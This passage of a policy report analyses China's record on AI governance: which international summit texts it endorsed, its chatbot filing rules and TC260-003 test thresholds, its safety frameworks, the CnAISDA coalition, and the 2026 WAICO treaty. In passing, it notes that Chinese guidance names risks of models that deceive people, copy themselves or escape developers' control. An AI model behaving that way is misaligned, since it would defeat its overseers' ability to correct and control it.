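Of the eight texts other than the two UN resolutions, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus, China endorsed four, the United States six and Britain seven. The United States endorsed all five texts from before 2025 but, after a change of government, only one of the three since. China endorsed two of the first five and two of the last three. By this count, China was more reluctant than the United States to endorse such texts before 2025 and has been less reluctant since.

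Which country hosted a summit doesn't explain China's choices. South Korea co-hosted the military AI summit in The Hague and hosted the next one in Seoul, but China endorsed only the text from The Hague. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and co-chaired the later AI summit in Seoul, and China endorsed only the Bletchley text.

China endorsed half of the eight texts, although other governments led the work on all of them. It therefore did not insist on writing the text itself, which is what Herman's explanation would suggest. Authorship may still have mattered where a text contained American or Western wording, as the Seoul blueprint did.

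Whether a text covers military use better explains China's choices. China endorsed three of the four civilian texts but only one of the four military ones. India endorsed the civilian statements at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi but none of the three REAIM texts, which makes it even more cautious than China on military AI. This reluctance isn't unique to China, because large military powers have more to lose from limits on weapons than most of the countries that endorse those limits.

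The content of the texts fits China's choices best. The four that China endorsed mostly contain opinions and general aims, while the four it stayed out of contain recommendations for particular tests, reviews or thresholds. But with only eight cases, it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. UN resolution 78/265 is also an exception, because China co-sponsored it despite its detailed list of safety measures. The UN setting and the words "where appropriate" may have made that list easier to accept.

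The United States has followed a similar pattern since 2025. It declined the detailed recommendations in A Coruña and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has the least content of the eight. Its refusal to sign the Paris statement doesn't fit this pattern, because that text also required very little.

Of the texts China did not sign, the Seoul ministerial statement stands out most, because it did not cover military use and almost every other government from the Bletchley summit endorsed it, including India and the United States. If China could have joined and declined, it most likely did not want to encourage outside evaluation of Chinese models or discuss shared limits on them.

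Because China has declined to sign some texts, its endorsements are slightly better evidence of its views. If it had signed everything, its support for the Bletchley passage on catastrophic harm would reveal almost nothing about what it thinks. But it evidently reads these texts closely enough to decline some, so it probably had no strong objection to that passage.

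## What the Chinese state did at home and in founding its own AI organization

Endorsing or declining a summit text demands little of a government, but China has also taken steps that demand more. Since 2022 it has put its companies under binding rules on AI, and in 2026 it signed and ratified a treaty that founds an international AI organisation in Shanghai. How much these steps show about China's willingness to accept limits depends on what the rules and the treaty cover.

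### How a chatbot gets permission to operate

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August, eleven weeks before the Bletchley summit, and apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", use training data from lawful sources, protect personal information and guard against discrimination. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities.

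If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. That covers almost any general chatbot. Companies prepare by testing themselves against a technical document, TC260-003, which a national standards committee published in February 2024. It has three main sets of numbers:

- **Training data.** A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and 96% have to pass.
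- **Answers.** The company puts at least 1,000 questions from its test bank to the model, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer.

The limit on wrong refusals stops a company from passing with a model that declines to discuss anything sensitive. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

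The company sends its results to the Cyberspace Administration's provincial office, which examines them and tests the model before the national office decides. The regulator counted 302 services that had completed this procedure by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Another 105 apps that run on already filed models went through a shorter local registration in 2024.

These duties burden companies, which have to pay people to check data and can't lawfully open a service to the Chinese public until they pass. The government softened the duties after its April 2023 draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version requires only that they take effective measures to improve it.

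### Strict on content, vague on severe risks

TC260-003 lists 31 risks that companies have to test for. Eight concern core socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial misconduct, seven the rights of other people, and two the reliability of specialised services such as medical advice. None is about helping someone build a biological weapon or about a model that evades its developers' control. Elsewhere in the document, the committee told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these dangers.

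The scope of the 2023 measures matters even more for severe risks, because they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for months, for instance to write its own software, before it had to file anything. In that period, the model could do serious harm if its developer lost control of it or hackers stole it. The Seoul signatories are supposed to start assessing risks earlier, during training where appropriate.

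Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. China's rules appear to be lighter on these points, based on the legal scholar Zhang Linghan's description of them.

Still, the filing procedure gives China a regulator with reviewers and the legal power to keep a model off the market, which most governments lack. The Cyberspace Administration could add a test for weapons knowledge to the filing requirements much more easily than a government starting from nothing could. It has done far more to control content than to address severe risks, probably because the Party worries most about content.

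### Did any rule follow from an international pledge?

| Measure | Date | Main subject | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | In force 1 March 2022 | What apps promote to users, and a right to switch recommendations off | Binding |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | In force 10 January 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Binding |
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force 15 August 2023 | Public chatbots and media generators | Binding |
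| *Bletchley Declaration* | *1 November 2023* | *Frontier AI* | *Non-binding* |
| TC260-003 | Issued 29 February 2024 | Tests for the filing procedure | Technical document that regulators rely on |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Issued 9 September 2024, revised 15 September 2025 | All AI risks, including severe ones | Guidance |
| Labelling measures | In force 1 September 2025 | Marks on AI-generated content | Binding |
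| Cybersecurity Law amendments | In force 1 January 2026 | One general article on AI, among other changes | Binding |

The three binding rules from before November 2023 can't have resulted from Bletchley or anything China endorsed later. They also came before China's own Global AI Governance Initiative.

Labelling is the most likely case of a Chinese rule that followed from an international pledge. In March 2024 China co-sponsored UN resolution 78/265, which encouraged labels on AI-generated content, and its own labelling measures took effect in September 2025. They require a visible or audible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden mark and tell viewers what they find. If the mark is missing but the file shows signs of AI generation, the platform must label it as suspected synthetic content. These requirements go well beyond the resolution. However,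 Chinese law had required labels on deepfakes since January 2023, so the government was extending its own rule and would probably have done so without the UN.

The amended Cybersecurity Law tasks the state with supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. It specifies little about what developers must do. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions, which the Cyberspace Administration first published as a draft in December 2025, deal with emotional dependence and self-harm. These are serious dangers to users, but not what the governments at Bletchley meant by frontier risk.

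So all of China's binding rules can be explained without an international pledge. China deserves some credit for this, because it regulated AI earlier than most countries and without foreign pressure. But however well China has kept its Bletchley promise of risk-based policies, the promise is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it required little that China would not have done anyway.

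Unlike an international commitment, the filing procedure is domestic law, so Chinese officials can amend, suspend or quietly stop enforcing it, and no foreign government has any right to object. Strict rules at home are therefore good evidence that Beijing is willing to restrict its companies, but weak evidence that it would let outsiders restrict China.

### The safety governance frameworks

International ideas are easier to find in China's guidance than in its laws. The committee behind TC260-003 released an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and said it carried out Xi's Initiative. This is the clearest case of a domestic document following an international one, although China wrote both.

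The Framework sorts risks into those that come from the technology, such as biased data or models that nobody can explain, and those that come from its use. The risks include help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI could one day escape human control. The Framework matches the risks with countermeasures and gives separate advice to developers, service providers and users. The second version, published a year later, covers loss of control and open-source models in more detail, and proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

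The Framework is neither a law nor a formal standard, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it. TC260-003 was also only a committee document, but companies follow it closely because regulators use it to judge their filings. The Framework's advice on severe risks could gain force in the same way. Adding a pass mark for dangerous capabilities to the filing tests would matter much more than a third version of the Framework.

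### A safety institute that represents China abroad

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models after Bletchley, and in November 2024 a group of these institutes formed an international network without China. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched three months later, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its founders described it as China's version of an AI safety institute.

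Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the most detailed account of the organization in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, based on dozens of interviews. They found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it was not set up to test models itself. Several members, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, already ran their own tests, though the quality of those tests was sometimes unclear.

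CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses. Prominent members include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. The most surprising participant is an institute of the industry ministry with little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for industrial development alongside the members who worry about safety.

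CnAISDA's leaders said the government supported it, and the three researchers found this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. The ambiguity is useful to Beijing because its experts can speak for China at a summit while the government remains free to disown what they say. The coalition also let officials avoid choosing one institution as the national authority on AI safety.

Founding CnAISDA was fairly cheap for the Chinese state, because a coalition whose members already pay their own researchers needs little new money or staff. Britain, by contrast, gave the team that became its institute an initial £100 million. Singer and colleagues think official support came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. They still regard the launch as a real victory for Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years and now had a better platform for persuading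 their government.

The Shanghai AI conference of July 2025 was proposed as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, and the result was mixed. CnAISDA's members launched the revised company commitments there, but the government's own announcements were mostly about cooperation and access and included no duty for Chinese developers to have their models tested for severe risks.

### From a proposal to a treaty in a year

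Premier Li Qiang made the largest of those announcements on 26 July 2025, when he proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. On the same day China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the plan's thirteen points cover topics such as data, energy, computing infrastructure, technical standards and training for developing countries. One is about safety and calls for risk assessments, information sharing about threats and an emergency response system. The plan is not binding. In it, China again supports the UN as the main forum for AI governance.

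*China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) includes in its account of the preparations the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November, which Xi attended. In June 2026 officials told a press conference in Beijing that China was speeding up the preparations, CGTN reported. Before the signing on 16 July, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

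Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai that day, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Malaysia. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, from the lifestyle site Supercar Blondie, has the full list, which matches Reuters' count of ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed.

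China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in the same session as a law against cross-border corruption, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The decision is one sentence long and contains no reservation.

This took 113 days from signature. Of the eleven older treaties, China ratified the Paris Agreement fastest, in 134 days. The comparison slightly favours WAICO, because the dates for the older treaties are when China deposited its ratification with another body. For WAICO, the Chinese government is itself the depositary, the office that receives and records other states' acceptances.

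The order in which China acted is more unusual than its speed. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and the high seas agreement only after enough other states had ratified them to ensure they would take effect. With WAICO, China acted before the other signatories, which foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun stressed three days after the vote, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). He called it proof of sincerity and firm commitment. It was also a practical necessity, because few governments would hurry to join an organisation in Shanghai that its own host had not accepted.

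Russia followed within two weeks. The state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a resolution accepting the agreement and that the Russian foreign ministry was to notify China. Official statements count all signatories as founding members, including those that have only signed the agreement.

It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian business site Klerk (2026) gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian resolution. The date more likely applies to the resolution, because Russian government acts often take effect a week after publication.

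### What the members accepted

The agreement makes WAICO "an independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mainly post-Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim. According to Klerk's summary, members will exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine.

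None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models, stop dangerous ones, report accidents or admit inspectors. Such duties would have been the most newsworthy part of the agreement, and China would have had good reason to publicize them, so the agreement very probably contains none.

The way Russia accepted the agreement also suggests that WAICO has little authority over its members. Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty on joining an international organisation if the treaty hands over state powers or makes the organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government accepted the agreement by its own resolution, so it evidently thought the agreement did neither. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the agreement seems high on obligation, since it is a treaty, and low on delegation.

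The official announcements also omit who pays, how members vote, how they settle disputes and how they can leave. These terms will determine how much control China has over WAICO. If members pay equal dues and have equal votes, the 37 others can outvote China. If votes are weighted by contributions, or if China pays for most of the staff, it will control the organisation in practice, regardless of the agreement's language on joint consultation.

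China signed the WAICO agreement on the first day and ratified it at once, so its timing here is fairly clear evidence against the claim that it signs early and defers its duties. But the agreement mainly creates an organisation and, as far as its official descriptions show, does not bind members on AI safety. Hosting will cost China money every year, but like its earlier diplomatic effort, that spending is better evidence that China wants influence than that it is willing to accept limits.

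A safety duty in WAICO would have been unusually informative because it would have fallen mostly on China. Few other members develop frontier models, and the United States is not a member. China could have offered to report serious incidents involving Chinese models to the other members, and no rival would have been able to demand more.

### The cases for and against WAICO

Supporters see WAICO as a remedy for the weak position of developing countries. *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in a November 2026 commentary that AI was advancing rapidly while its governance remained fragmented, and that developing countries had far too little say. The membership partly supports this view, since only four of the 37 signatories named in July (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had been among the countries at Bletchley.

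UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading AI institution. Guests at a ceremony tend to be polite, and Xinhua chose the quotations, but Guterres could have stayed away if he considered WAICO a threat to the UN.

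Critics see an attempt by China to control the rules of AI. The Italian newspaper La Verità made this accusation in the headline *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe is falling behind"). The article contrasts an America that puts safety first with a China that promotes technological cooperation. This description of America is hard to reconcile with the American position at the Paris summit.

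The critics' argument about how China set up WAICO is stronger. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, keeps its treaty records and was the first to ratify. The training and technology WAICO distributes may lead members to adopt Chinese technical standards. China could also cite the 38 signatures as international support for its approach to AI without letting anyone examine a Chinese model.

WAICO also departs from China's earlier position. In 2023 China wanted talks on a new AI institution to take place within the UN, where the United States and its allies would have had a say in the design. The organisation China founded three years later is independent of the UN, although Klerk reports that it will treat the UN as the central forum. China may have concluded that the UN was too slow, or that the United States would block anything substantial there. Either would be an understandable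 reason to go ahead with willing partners, but no other member of WAICO has both AI developers comparable to China's and a strong interest in checking on China's developers.
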